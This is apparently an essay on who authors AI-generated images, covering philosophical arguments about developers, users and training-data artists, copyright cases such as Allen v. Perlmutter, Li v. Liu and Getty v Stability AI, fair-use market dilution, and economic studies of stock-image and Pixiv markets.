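Dominic Lopes accepted in 2003 that people see real things through photographs, but argued that this differs from seeing them face to face and can be rewarding in its own way. His defense of photography doesn't apply to generated pictures, because nobody sees a real lighthouse through a generated picture of one.

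### Developers and the artists behind the training images

Developers choose the training images and decide whose ratings will shape the results, so their decisions affect every picture a generator makes. People often credit whoever built an art-making system. Hertzmann imagines an "Intent Machine" that picks a subject and an attitude at random, pays online workers to turn them into pictures, and writes the artist's statement. He expects that people would call its builder the real artist. In the interview *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People* (Bauman, 2026), he treats Botto, an image-making system that takes feedback from people, as something Mario Klingemann built and set up. *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* (Vlaad, 2026) suggests that an image generator could itself be a work of art, authored by its developers.

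The objection is that Klingemann set out to make an artwork, while the developers of a commercial generator set out to make a product for whatever pictures people might want. They had no intentions about this lighthouse. They are more like the chemists who decided how a brand of color film would render red. Those chemists influenced the look of millions of photographs, but nobody says they authored them.

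The picture depends on the work of the artists behind the training images. Without paintings and photographs of lighthouses, the model couldn't produce a convincing one, and the Ghibli-style family portraits of 2025 would have been impossible without Studio Ghibli's films. But Mag Uidhir's discussion of appropriation suggests that dependence isn't enough to make these artists authors of the picture. In 1964 Elaine Sturtevant made the print *Warhol Flowers* with the same screen that Andy Warhol had used for his *Flowers*. Mag Uidhir argues that Warhol is not an author of Sturtevant's work, because his intentions play no part in its being the work it is. Likewise, an illustrator who drew a lighthouse in 1998 had no intentions about a book cover in 2026.

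This doesn't settle her complaint, since Mag Uidhir treats whether appropriation is theft as a separate question from authorship. It also doesn't make the user the author in her place. Sturtevant chose Warhol's screen and meant viewers to notice, whereas the publisher's employee doesn't know whose lighthouses went into the cover. The artist's claim is stronger when a user requests her style by name, because the most expressive part of the picture may then come from decisions she made on purpose, though for other pictures.

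### The model and Hertzmann's argument

The best argument for counting the model as the author is that it determines more of the picture than anyone else does. Arielli says that a generator may act with more autonomy than Druet did, but that authorship also requires intention and accountability. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, gives similar grounds for denying that today's systems are authors.

Young and Terrone compare the model to wine. If one person pours a glass while another photographs the splash, neither controls the splash's exact shape, but the wine deserves no credit for the photographs. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model, unlike wine, responds to what the words in a prompt mean. Young and Terrone answer that a procedure that runs by itself is still very different from an agent with intentions, and that co-authors need the same kind of agency. Their answer depends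 on what models are like, since the working definition would have to count a model as an author if it left the lighthouse door open to convey something.

Hertzmann's argument that computers don't make art is meant to hold however good their pictures become:

1. Art is a social act, which people evolved to perform in order to communicate, show off and share things with one another.
2. Only social agents can take part in such an act, meaning beings with something like the status of persons, who deserve empathy and ethical consideration.
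3. Computers are not social agents.
4. So computers don't make art.

In support, Hertzmann notes that people readily accept a small child's clumsy drawing as art but don't regard the Grand Canyon as art. They are also open to the idea of an animal artist, even if they doubt that this describes the trained elephants and chimpanzees whose handlers decide when a painting is finished and which ones to show. "My dog is more of a 'person' than any computer," he told Bauman. His 2018 paper also described machine learning as glorified data fitting and stressed how brittle it was. That description is a poor guide to the systems of 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

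A common reply is that Hertzmann has explained who gets the credit, but not who shaped the image. He told Bauman that he is explaining why people haven't accepted any computer as an artist, not merely saying that they shouldn't. He also expects that people would accept AI agents as artists more readily if they came to treat them like people, a prospect he finds scary. But if the public grew fond of an image generator, the generator would still produce the lighthouse the same way. If the picture's authorship would change anyway, Hertzmann is relying on the recognition definition, which has trouble with van Meegeren's Vermeer.

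Hertzmann could answer that shaping an image isn't enough for authorship either, since the wine shaped the splash. That is true, but the wine had no intentions, and that is why it isn't an author, regardless of how anyone feels about wine.

### All of them jointly, or nobody

If no candidate did enough to be the author alone, perhaps they are the author together. The Schirn, an art museum in Frankfurt, takes a broad version of this view in *Work Without Author, Art Without the Human?*, which describes both art and AI as "entangled authorships" of people, machines and resources. Vlaad proposes that some generated images have a "conjunctive" author, Mag Uidhir's term for a group that is the author although none of its members is. Mag Uidhir's example is Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid, who said that only they as a team were the author of their painting *United States: Most Wanted* (1994).

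But Komar and Melamid worked together. Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, sets out two theories of collective authorship. The first requires each member of the group to intend to make the work with the others. The second requires the members to commit themselves to acting as a single body, even if none of them individually intends the result. The developers, the publisher's employee and the illustrator from 1998 meet neither condition, and an illustrator who is suing over the use of her work has certainly made no such commitment. Contributing to the picture therefore doesn't make them joint authors.

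The remaining possibility is that nobody is the author. Trogdon argues that even works made entirely by people can lack one. The spoof film *Casino Royale* (1967) had twelve screenwriters and seven directors, who shot separate episodes and were told not to communicate with each other. Its producer, Charles Feldman, admitted he had lost control. Trogdon thinks the film may have no author on one leading theory, and that a film made in a similar way certainly could have none.

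Trogdon also raises, but does not solve, a puzzle about authorless works. On a plausible view, a work is complete only when its author has finished with it, so a work without an author could never be complete. The user decides when a generated cover is finished, but that need not make the user its author, since an editor can also declare a manuscript finished without having written it. A more practical worry is that nobody will answer for an offensive picture if it has no author, but the publisher can still answer for publishing it.

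It is therefore reasonable to say that an expressive feature has no author if no one decided on it. This is probably true of most expressive features in a picture made from one short prompt.

### Choosing one picture in 1,000

Vlaad argues that AI-generated texts have no author and that the person who writes the prompt is a curator, who discovers the text instead of creating it. That description is at least as apt for someone who runs an image generator 1,000 times with no prompt and keeps one picture. The chooser is responsible for people seeing this picture, but not for anything in it. They may have an excellent reason for choosing it, such as the open door it shows, but the door would have been open even if they had not chosen the picture. The chooser could still be the author of an exhibition or, like Duchamp, of a readymade.

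Repeatedly selecting pictures with an aim in mind can make someone an author, even if they never write a word, when each choice affects the next batch. Scott Draves's *Electric Sheep*, a system from the 1990s, evolved abstract animations in response to thousands of viewers' votes. A single user can steer an image generator in a similar way by repeatedly asking for variations on the best picture so far. After thirty rounds, a door in the picture may be open because the user kept favoring versions in which it was ajar. Dog breeders are responsible for a breed's short legs in the same sense, because they chose which dogs to breed.

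### Training a model on one's own drawings

An artist who trains a model on their own drawings is the user, in part the developer, and an artist behind the training images. They are rarely the only artist behind those images. A few hundred drawings are too few to train a versatile generator from scratch, so artists usually adapt a model already trained on other people's pictures.

Even if a model were trained only on one artist's work, the artist wouldn't automatically be the author of everything in its pictures. They would be responsible for the style of line and shadow, because they developed it on purpose and chose to reproduce it, but not for a lighthouse being on the left if the random seed determined its position. They would need to prompt, select and edit, like anyone else, to be responsible for details like that.

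The painter Harold Cohen found another limit in AARON, a program he wrote and worked on for decades. It could have kept producing good pictures forever without changes to its code, but Cohen couldn't imagine a human artist doing the same. "The human artist is modified in the act of making art," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Hertzmann. A model trained on an artist's past drawings can keep producing work in that style after the artist would have moved on.

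*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two studies in which 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings, described as the work of an artist who had painted by hand, used a standard image generator, or used one personalized to their own work. Participants gave the artist more credit, and a stronger claim to authorship and commercial rights, when they thought the generator was personalized rather than standard. But they didn't like the paintings any better, and they were no more willing to call them "true art".

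## What copyright law says about authorship and training

In copyright law, authorship determines who can stop other people from copying a picture, and which parts of it. A publisher that uses a generated picture of a lighthouse on a novel's cover needs to know whether a rival can put the same picture on another book. An illustrator whose drawings helped train the generator wants to know whether the developer needed her permission. Judges treat these as separate questions, and they could decide both that the publisher can't stop the rival and that the developer didn't need the illustrator's permission.

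### Sarony's photograph

Photography was still fairly new when American courts first had to decide whether a machine-made picture could have an author. In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in New York, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without his permission. The company argued, much as Scruton did a century later, that a photograph only records what is in front of the lens. In 1884 the Supreme Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

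A photographer's copyright doesn't cover everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a photograph of a man carrying his daughter piggyback near a church. The photographer had a valid copyright, but it didn't cover the pose, the clothes or the church. American officials now treat generated pictures the same way, recognizing copyright in some features but not others.

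### Why a prompt isn't enough

In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI, the U.S. Copyright Office said that people own the expression they contribute to a picture, even if the picture also contains generated material. It said they don't own parts they had too little control over, and that prompts alone didn't give people enough control with the generators then in general use.

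The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in Jason Allen's suit over his prizewinning Midjourney picture, gives the reasoning in more detail:

1. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself.
2. An author is someone who turns an idea into a fixed expression.
3. A prompt supplies ideas, and the generator determines how to express them.
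4. So writing a prompt doesn't make someone the author of the picture.

To support the third step, the Office points to twelve pictures that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the eyes differ. Midjourney also warned in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

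These examples show that a prompt leaves a lot open, but it may still determine some of an image's expression. A prompt for a laid table with one chair, seen from above in gray morning light, describes some of what an illustrator would put on the cover. The Office would probably call this a detailed idea, but the difference between a detailed idea and an expression is a matter of degree.

The law doesn't require authors to do the physical work. In *Andrien* (1991), an appeals court held that a man who assembled several maps and had a printing firm combine them could be the author of the result, because he had directed the work in detail and the printers only had to transcribe it. In *M.G.B. Homes* (1990), a builder gave a design firm a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings, but the court held that he wasn't an author. The Copyright Office thinks someone who prompts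 a generator is like the builder. This view is close to the patron argument about authorship in general, except that a court can recognize a copyright in part of a picture and leave the rest without an owner.

Users can earn protection in other ways. If the illustrator uploads her own drawing of the table and has a generator color it, she keeps her copyright in whatever parts of the drawing remain visible in the result. A user can also own the arrangement of several generated pictures, or edits to a picture if they are creative enough. Hard work alone isn't enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that copyright depends on originality, not effort.

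### From Zarya to Allen

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office replaced the book's original registration with a narrower one covering the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. Under this decision, someone else could probably reuse a single picture but couldn't reproduce the pages.

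Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and listed a computer system he called the Creativity Machine as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, pointing out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse or children, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), so the ruling stands. It doesn't establish how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person was the author.

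The Office was more receptive to *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which it registered in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, had started with a generated picture of a woman's face and then repeatedly marked an area, generated new material for it and chose which version to keep. The Office at first refused to register the picture, but registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated pieces after seeing how he had made it. Keirsey had decided what went where, as a collage artist does. But a copyright in an arrangement is narrow and probably wouldn't stop someone from using one of the pieces in a different picture.

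Allen wanted a copyright in his whole picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had entered at least 624 prompts, chosen a result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He declined to show the Copyright Office his prompts because that might be like explaining a magic trick. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney picture. He refused, and sued in federal court in Colorado.

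Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. Photographers also use a machine, and many good photographs depend on luck. He argues that an artist can adopt an accidental result as his own, citing *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), in which an appeals court suggested that an engraver could own a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder.

The Office agrees that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship, but says that Sarony arranged what was in the picture and that Allen describes nothing comparable. Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, their dresses or the direction of the light. The engraver's slip was at least the engraver's own. The Office thinks that accepting a Midjourney picture is more like approving someone else's work or cultivating natural beauty. It cites a 2011 decision that a wildflower garden couldn't be copyrighted because its form came from nature.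 If that comparison is right, Young and Terrone's gardener could be an artist and still own no copyright.

The number of prompts doesn't help Allen's case much. The Office takes it as a sign of how little control he had, and says there's no evidence that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one. But its own brief describes his use of Midjourney's variations feature, which makes four new pictures resembling one that the user has chosen. Choices made with this feature affect later pictures, though loosely. The Office therefore oversimplifies when it says that Allen could only accept each picture or reject it and try again.

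In a footnote that may matter more in the long run, the Office notes that the case doesn't concern generators released since early 2025 that let users edit a picture in plain English. Even a complete victory over Allen would therefore leave open whether someone who spends a week editing a picture this way has enough control to be its author. The Colorado court may not have ruled yet, since the latest entry on Law360's page tracking the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, dates from 20 January 2026 and is about this brief.

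The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing generated material by January 2025, and its brief a year later mentions thousands. In the United States, the publisher of the lighthouse novel could probably own the cover's lettering and layout if a designer made them, but not a lighthouse generated from one short prompt. An illustrator can sell the publisher exclusive rights to her picture, which is one commercial advantage she still has over the generator.

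### Li v. Liu and later rulings

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture that the U.S. Copyright Office would probably have refused to register. The plaintiff, Li, had generated the portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion and posted it online. A blogger named Liu then used it, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

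The judges treated Stable Diffusion as a tool. Li had chosen and ordered the words of the prompt, set the technical parameters and adjusted both after seeing the first results, and the judges found that the picture reflected Li's aesthetic choices. They looked for a personal contribution that was visible in the picture. The US Copyright Office instead asks whether the user determined the expression, which is harder to show when the seed determined so much of it. Li could also regenerate the picture from the recorded prompts and settings, whereas Allen kept his prompts secret.

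Other Chinese courts have since followed *Li v. Liu* but haven't protected every picture made from a prompt. A court in Changshu recognized copyright in a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped structure, which its maker had refined with further prompts and then edited in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer couldn't reproduce the pictures or show enough of a creative contribution. A user who wants protection in China therefore has good reason to save the prompts, settings and intermediate versions. Proof also mattered in Prague, where a court ruled in 2023 against a man who claimed to be the author of a DALL-E picture but offered little evidence besides his own statement.

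### Consent, credit and payment

The illustrators and photographers whose pictures trained the generators make three claims that people often run together:

- **Consent:** developers should ask before using a picture for training.
- **Credit:** developers or users should name the people whose work they relied on.
- **Payment:** artists should receive money when their pictures help to build a product.

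Consent, credit and payment are separate, so an artist can get one or two without the rest. A government could let developers train on any picture for a fixed fee, in which case artists would get paid but couldn't refuse. A photographer could let anyone use her pictures as long as they name her, which gives consent and requires credit but brings in no money.

American law gives the most support to consent. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work, and developers copy pictures to train on them. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports, for instance, that the photography company Evox is suing Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt for allegedly using at least 100,000 of its car photographs without permission. But an owner can't prevent a "fair use", and the main dispute in the American cases is still whether training is one.

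The right to credit is much weaker. American law has no general rule that people must name an artist whose work they use. Artists have instead relied on a law against removing copyright information, such as a name or a watermark, from a work. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed one such suit but allowed the artist to try again. Credit would also be difficult to assign, because a generated image of a lighthouse may draw on thousands of pictures without relying heavily on any of them.

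Whether copyright owners can charge for training mostly depends on whether developers need their permission, and the owner is often not the artist. According to the English High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), some photographers license their pictures to Getty, while others cover an event for a day rate under contracts that transfer the copyright to Getty or give it a perpetual exclusive license. For those event pictures, Getty, rather than the photographer, can generally grant or refuse permission for training, and what the photographer receives depends on the contract.

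### Style and particular works

Many illustrators object most strongly when a user types their name and gets a picture that looks like theirs. Copyright protects individual drawings, not styles, so it gives them little help if the picture doesn't resemble any particular work. The usual justification is that later artists need to be able to use existing styles. If Monet had owned loose brushwork and broken color, he could have stopped other people from painting as Impressionists. A style is also hard to define precisely enough for anyone to know when they are infringing it.

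The same distinction between idea and expression counts against Allen. The Office says he confuses the idea of a style, such as Renaissance art, with a particular expression of it. So a user who writes "in the style of" an illustrator doesn't gain a copyright by naming the style, and the illustrator can't object merely because the style is hers. Studio Ghibli has rights in its films and characters, but it doesn't own the look of the family portraits of 2025.

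To win a case about a finished picture, an artist normally has to show that the defendant copied her work and that the picture is substantially similar to something protected in it. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his artwork. A New York judge dismissed his claims for now because he hadn't shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

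Developers can't use the same defense for training, though, because they copied whole drawings and not just the style, even if no drawing reappears in a generated picture. The largest suits therefore concern the copying during training, the contents of the model, or both.

### The suits against Stability AI and Midjourney

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed, including the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the artists' works, but dismissed the claims about removed copyright information.

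Nearly four years after the artists sued, the court still hasn't decided whether the training was lawful. Orrick has scheduled a hearing for 29 September 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He hasn't set a trial date. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, partly because it publicized a list of artists whose styles its software could imitate. The artists object to Midjourney using their names without consent, which may be worse for them than not being credited.

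An English court ruled on Getty's case against Stability AI in November 2025, but Getty had dropped its most important claims by then. It dropped the claim that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train its model, conceding during the trial that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped the claim that some generated pictures copied its photographs, since Stability had blocked the prompts used to produce them.

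Getty's main remaining copyright argument was about imports. British law restricts dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, like a model that people download, but she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In an earlier case about video games, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy while it briefly held the copied data. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that the network learns in training, had never held any photographs.

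Getty warned that developers could get around British copyright by training abroad and importing the result. Smith answered that Parliament couldn't have intended the rule to cover a model that isn't a copy. Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, because some early versions of the model had generated pictures with its watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the appeal against the copyright ruling that Getty took to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

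Smith's conclusion depends on what the model contains. A week after her judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because they had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them. Image generators can also sometimes reproduce a training image closely. If the Andersen plaintiffs prove that Stable Diffusion stored their pictures in some form, Orrick will be considering facts that Getty never alleged.

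The film studios' cases depend less on this technical question. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Their complaints include generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny. Copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character in new poses and settings, so the studios can point to recognizable copies, which an illustrator with a distinctive way of drawing fog cannot do.

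Midjourney is trying to narrow the studios' case. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited secondary liability (responsibility for another party's infringement) in a case about internet providers. The studios reply that a company can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The dispute is partly about whether Midjourney or its subscribers are responsible for the copying. A magistrate judge has also ordered the studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The studios can object to Midjourney's use of their characters while using generators themselves, so their victory wouldn't necessarily protect people who draw for a living.

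Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new American copyright suits over AI in that month alone.

### Is a flood of competing pictures a legal harm?

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The usual harm under the last factor is a copy that replaces the original, such as a pirated print that someone buys instead of an authorized one. Most generated lighthouses don't copy any particular picture. The artists therefore need a broader theory, often called market dilution:

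1. The law considers any effect of the use on the market for the original work.
2. Training on illustrators' pictures lets a generator produce huge numbers of competing pictures.
3. These reduce demand for the illustrators' work, even if none of them copies it.
4. So the harm counts against treating the training as fair use.

The Copyright Office endorsed this theory in the pre-publication version of its report on training, released in May 2025. It argued that the statute refers to any effect on the market, and that the speed and scale of generation threaten markets for the same kinds of work as the training material. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". The report doesn't bind judges, and two of them disagreed about the theory within weeks.

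*Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* both concerned language models trained on books. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. He held that copyright isn't meant to protect authors from that kind of competition. Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison inapt because one company's model can produce far more than any number of pupils. He thought such competition would often defeat a fair-use defense, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it.

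Alsup objects mainly to the first step. An illustrator has never been able to sue a younger rival who studied her books and then took her clients. If dilution counts, artists gain some protection against competition in a style or genre, which copyright otherwise denies them. Chhabria answers that the rival didn't have to copy millions of works without permission, and that fair use is an exception the copier has to justify. This answer seems stronger the more the harm comes from the copying.

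The third step raises a problem of causation. If a developer had left one illustrator's 200 drawings out of the training data, the generator would be almost exactly as good, and she would have lost the same commissions. Without any unlicensed pictures, the generator might be much worse, but if it would have been just as good, the unlicensed copying didn't cause the flood. The theory is therefore more convincing for artists as a group than for any one of them, while fair use usually concerns the market for particular works.

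Artists can also argue that they lost license fees that developers could have paid for their pictures. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued in a brief against OpenAI that robust markets for training licenses already exist. Developers reply that the argument is circular, because artists lose a fee only if the law entitled them to one. The federal appeals court in New York partly answered this objection in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about photocopied journal articles. It held that lost fees count when a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. Every license a developer buys therefore makes the artists' argument somewhat stronger.

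Law360's *IP Notebook* still calls dilution, the theory of harm from competing AI works, "unsettled". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected a fair-use defense in 2026, but the case was about a legal research startup, and the judges stressed that it didn't involve generative AI. Even a court that accepts dilution in principle will want the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. Illustrators would need to show that buyers chose generated pictures when they would otherwise have paid a person.

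## What happened to human artists on image platforms

Economists call it substitution when a buyer takes a generated picture instead of one made by a person. Crowding out is when artists make fewer pictures, or leave a market, because generated pictures have entered it. Either can happen without the other, since an illustrator can lose buyers but keep drawing as much as before, or quit before losing any. A market expands when buyers buy more pictures in total, whether generated or made by people.

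Market expansion, crowding out and substitution can all happen in one market at the same time. Suppose a stock-image site, which licenses ready-made pictures to publishers and businesses, offers 400 human-made pictures of lighthouses and sells 225 of them in a year. It then admits generated pictures. A year later it offers 300 human-made lighthouses and 500 generated ones, and buyers take 116 of the human-made pictures and 155 of the generated ones. The market has expanded, because total sales have grown from 225 to 271. There is crowding out, because the number of human-made pictures on offer has fallen by a quarter. There is also substitution, but the fall in human-made sales from 225 to 116 overstates it, because buyers have fewer human-made pictures to choose from. The share of human-made pictures that sell is a better sign of substitution, and it has fallen from 56% to 39%.

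If the site announces record sales while its illustrators complain that they are losing their customers, both may be right.

### Difference-in-differences

The main studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one. Counting pictures before and after a generator arrives wouldn't isolate its effect, because artists also post more or less for other reasons, such as holidays or a popular new game.

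Suppose digital illustrators post 1,000 pictures on a site in the month before a generator launches and 900 in a month soon after. Meanwhile, the number of pictures jewelers post of their work rises 5%, from 200 to 210. If the illustrators' posts would have grown at the same rate without the generator, they would have posted 1,050 pictures. The estimated effect of the generator is the shortfall of 150 pictures, or about 14%.

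This calculation assumes that, without the generator, posting by illustrators and jewelers would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' posting rose and fell together in earlier months. The calculation also assumes that the generator didn't affect the jewelers. If they posted more because viewers grew tired of generated images and turned to jewelry, part of the 14% reflects the increase in jewelers' posts.

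With thousands of artists and many months, researchers fit an equation like this one:

$$\ln \mathrm{E}[Y_{it}]=\beta\,(\text{Exposed}_i\times\text{After}_t)+\mu_i+\lambda_t$$

*Y_it* is the number of pictures that artist *i* posts in month *t*. The term *μ_i* accounts for how much that artist usually posts, *λ_t* accounts for whatever affects everyone that month, and *β* is the effect of the generator on exposed artists. Because the equation uses logarithms, the formula *e^β* − 1 is needed to convert *β* into a percentage change. The conversion hardly matters for small effects, such as a *β* of −0.107, which is a fall of 10.1%, but a *β* of 0.786 is a rise of 119% rather than 79%.

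### A stock-image marketplace

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, without naming it. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would let people sell generated pictures, and the policy took effect six months later. In *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a later talk on the research, Goldberg (2026) says that sellers had to label generated pictures. The site still banned generated news pictures and generated pictures of real brands such as Starbucks or Tesla, mainly because of copyright concerns.

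The researchers treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. Of these terms, 395 were for brands, whose pictures served as a comparison group, and the rest were for things like "tennis ball". Buyers pay the same for every picture on the site, so sellers of generated pictures couldn't compete by charging less.

Goldberg and Lam begin with a model to show that the outcome isn't obvious. Each potential seller decides whether to offer a picture made with AI, one made without it, or nothing, depending on what it would cost to make. Each potential buyer decides whether searching the site is worth the trouble. Those who search come across one picture at random and buy it if it suits them. The share of potential buyers who search is

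$$\xi=\frac{m_N\rho_N+m_G\rho_G}{m_N+m_G}+v\,(m_N+m_G)$$

*m_N* and *m_G* are the shares of potential sellers who offer a non-AI picture and a generated one, and *ρ_N* and *ρ_G* are the chances that each kind of picture suits the buyer who finds it. The fraction is therefore the average chance of finding something suitable. The last term is the appeal of a wider choice, and *v* measures how much buyers care about it.

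More pictures attract more buyers, but those buyers are spread over more pictures. If the generated pictures are bad enough, searching becomes so tedious that buyers leave and total sales shrink, a severe case of what economists call congestion. If they are about as good as the others but much cheaper to make, total sales grow while each picture's chance of selling falls. If they are far better, the remaining sellers may all do well, but people working without AI may disappear from the market.

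The lighthouse figures above come from this formula, with 1,000 potential sellers, 2,000 potential buyers and *v* set at 0.5. A non-AI picture suits a buyer 25% of the time and a generated one 20%. So generated pictures can take sales from human-made ones and expand the market even if they are slightly worse.

On the real site, the number of active sellers per month rose by 88% relative to the brand markets once generated pictures went on sale. The number of sellers offering non-AI pictures fell by about 22%. This count includes only sellers who uploaded at least one non-AI picture that month, so the drop also includes photographers who switched entirely to generators. Sellers uploaded 20% fewer new non-AI pictures, and sales of non-AI pictures fell by 32%. As in the lighthouse example, sales fell by a larger percentage than the number of pictures, which is good evidence of substitution as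 well as crowding out.

Goldberg and Lam write in their introduction that the number of new images rose by 78% and sales by 39%, which would mean that sales per image fell by about 22% (1.39/1.78 = 0.78). But these percentages appear to be unconverted values of *β*, 0.786 and 0.390. After conversion, the number of images rose by 119%, a figure they give later in the paper, and sales rose by 48%, so sales per image fell by about 33%. They also estimate the change directly and find that the share of new images that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points. This is about a fifth of the average share before the policy, which was 24% in the markets open to generated pictures. The two methods average over markets differently, so their results needn't agree exactly. A reasonable summary is that a new image's chance of selling fell by between a fifth and a third.

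The introduction also says that variety rose by 28 to 35%, but the decimal point is probably misplaced. The paper's tables show that new images moved away from the average of each market's older ones by only about 2.8 to 3.5%, depending on the measure of distance between pictures.

The loss of non-AI sales is better established than the growth in total sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that each sale took place in the picture's first month. When they spread the sales over later months instead, the growth in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while non-AI sales still fell by about a third. Some of the growth may also have been sales taken from rival sites. The data also leave out companies that generate their own pictures instead of licensing any, although the researchers think this is less common among stock-image customers,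 who pay partly for clear rights.

Non-AI uploads fell less in markets for pictures of people (17%) than in other markets (23%), but total uploads grew faster (145% compared with 87%). The site requires a signed release for any picture in which a person is recognizable. The growth in total uploads shows that this rule didn't keep out generated pictures of people, though it might have protected photographers who work with models.

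Goldberg and Lam warn in their abstract that small niche markets are particularly at risk, but their estimates are more mixed. Non-AI uploads fell by 13% in smaller markets and 25% in larger ones, and non-AI sales also fell less in the smaller markets. However, the number of generated pictures grew faster in smaller markets, and a non-AI picture's chance of selling fell by 7 percentage points there, compared with 4 in larger markets. Artists in smaller markets therefore face more competition and have a harder time getting noticed, but they aren't more likely to have quit than those in larger markets.

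The researchers think mostly weaker sellers left. They trained software on earlier sales to predict which pictures would sell, and it scored new non-AI pictures slightly higher than earlier ones. But sales of non-AI pictures also became much more concentrated among a few sellers, which suggests some of those who left had been selling a lot.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Unlike stock-image sellers, who supply businesses, people on Pixiv mostly post for fans. Kim and colleagues followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had used the site before NovelAI launched its generator in October 2022. The following month, generated work made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, so the researchers could compare illustrators with the less affected comic artists.

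Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Commercial illustrators, who linked to a shop or subscription page in more than half of their posts, cut back by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. The most prolific 1%, who had been posting about 12 or more pictures a month, reduced their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI to help with sketches or details.

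After the launch, fewer than 0.5% of established artists on Pixiv posted mostly generated work. This is a lower bound on their use of AI, because it leaves out anyone who generated a sketch and painted over it. Most of the generated illustrations, and so most of the new competition, came from newcomers to the site. About 23,000 illustrators joined after the launch and posted mostly generated pictures, averaging 15 posts a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators.

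Established illustrators also lost some of their audience. On Pixiv, where users bookmark pictures to save them, new bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the statistical controls. This matters to illustrators who post for free hoping that some viewers will later pay for a subscription or a commission. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already started to diverge two months before the launch, which slightly weakens the comparison. Kim and colleagues attribute the early divergence to an unusually large fair for self-published comics in August 2022.

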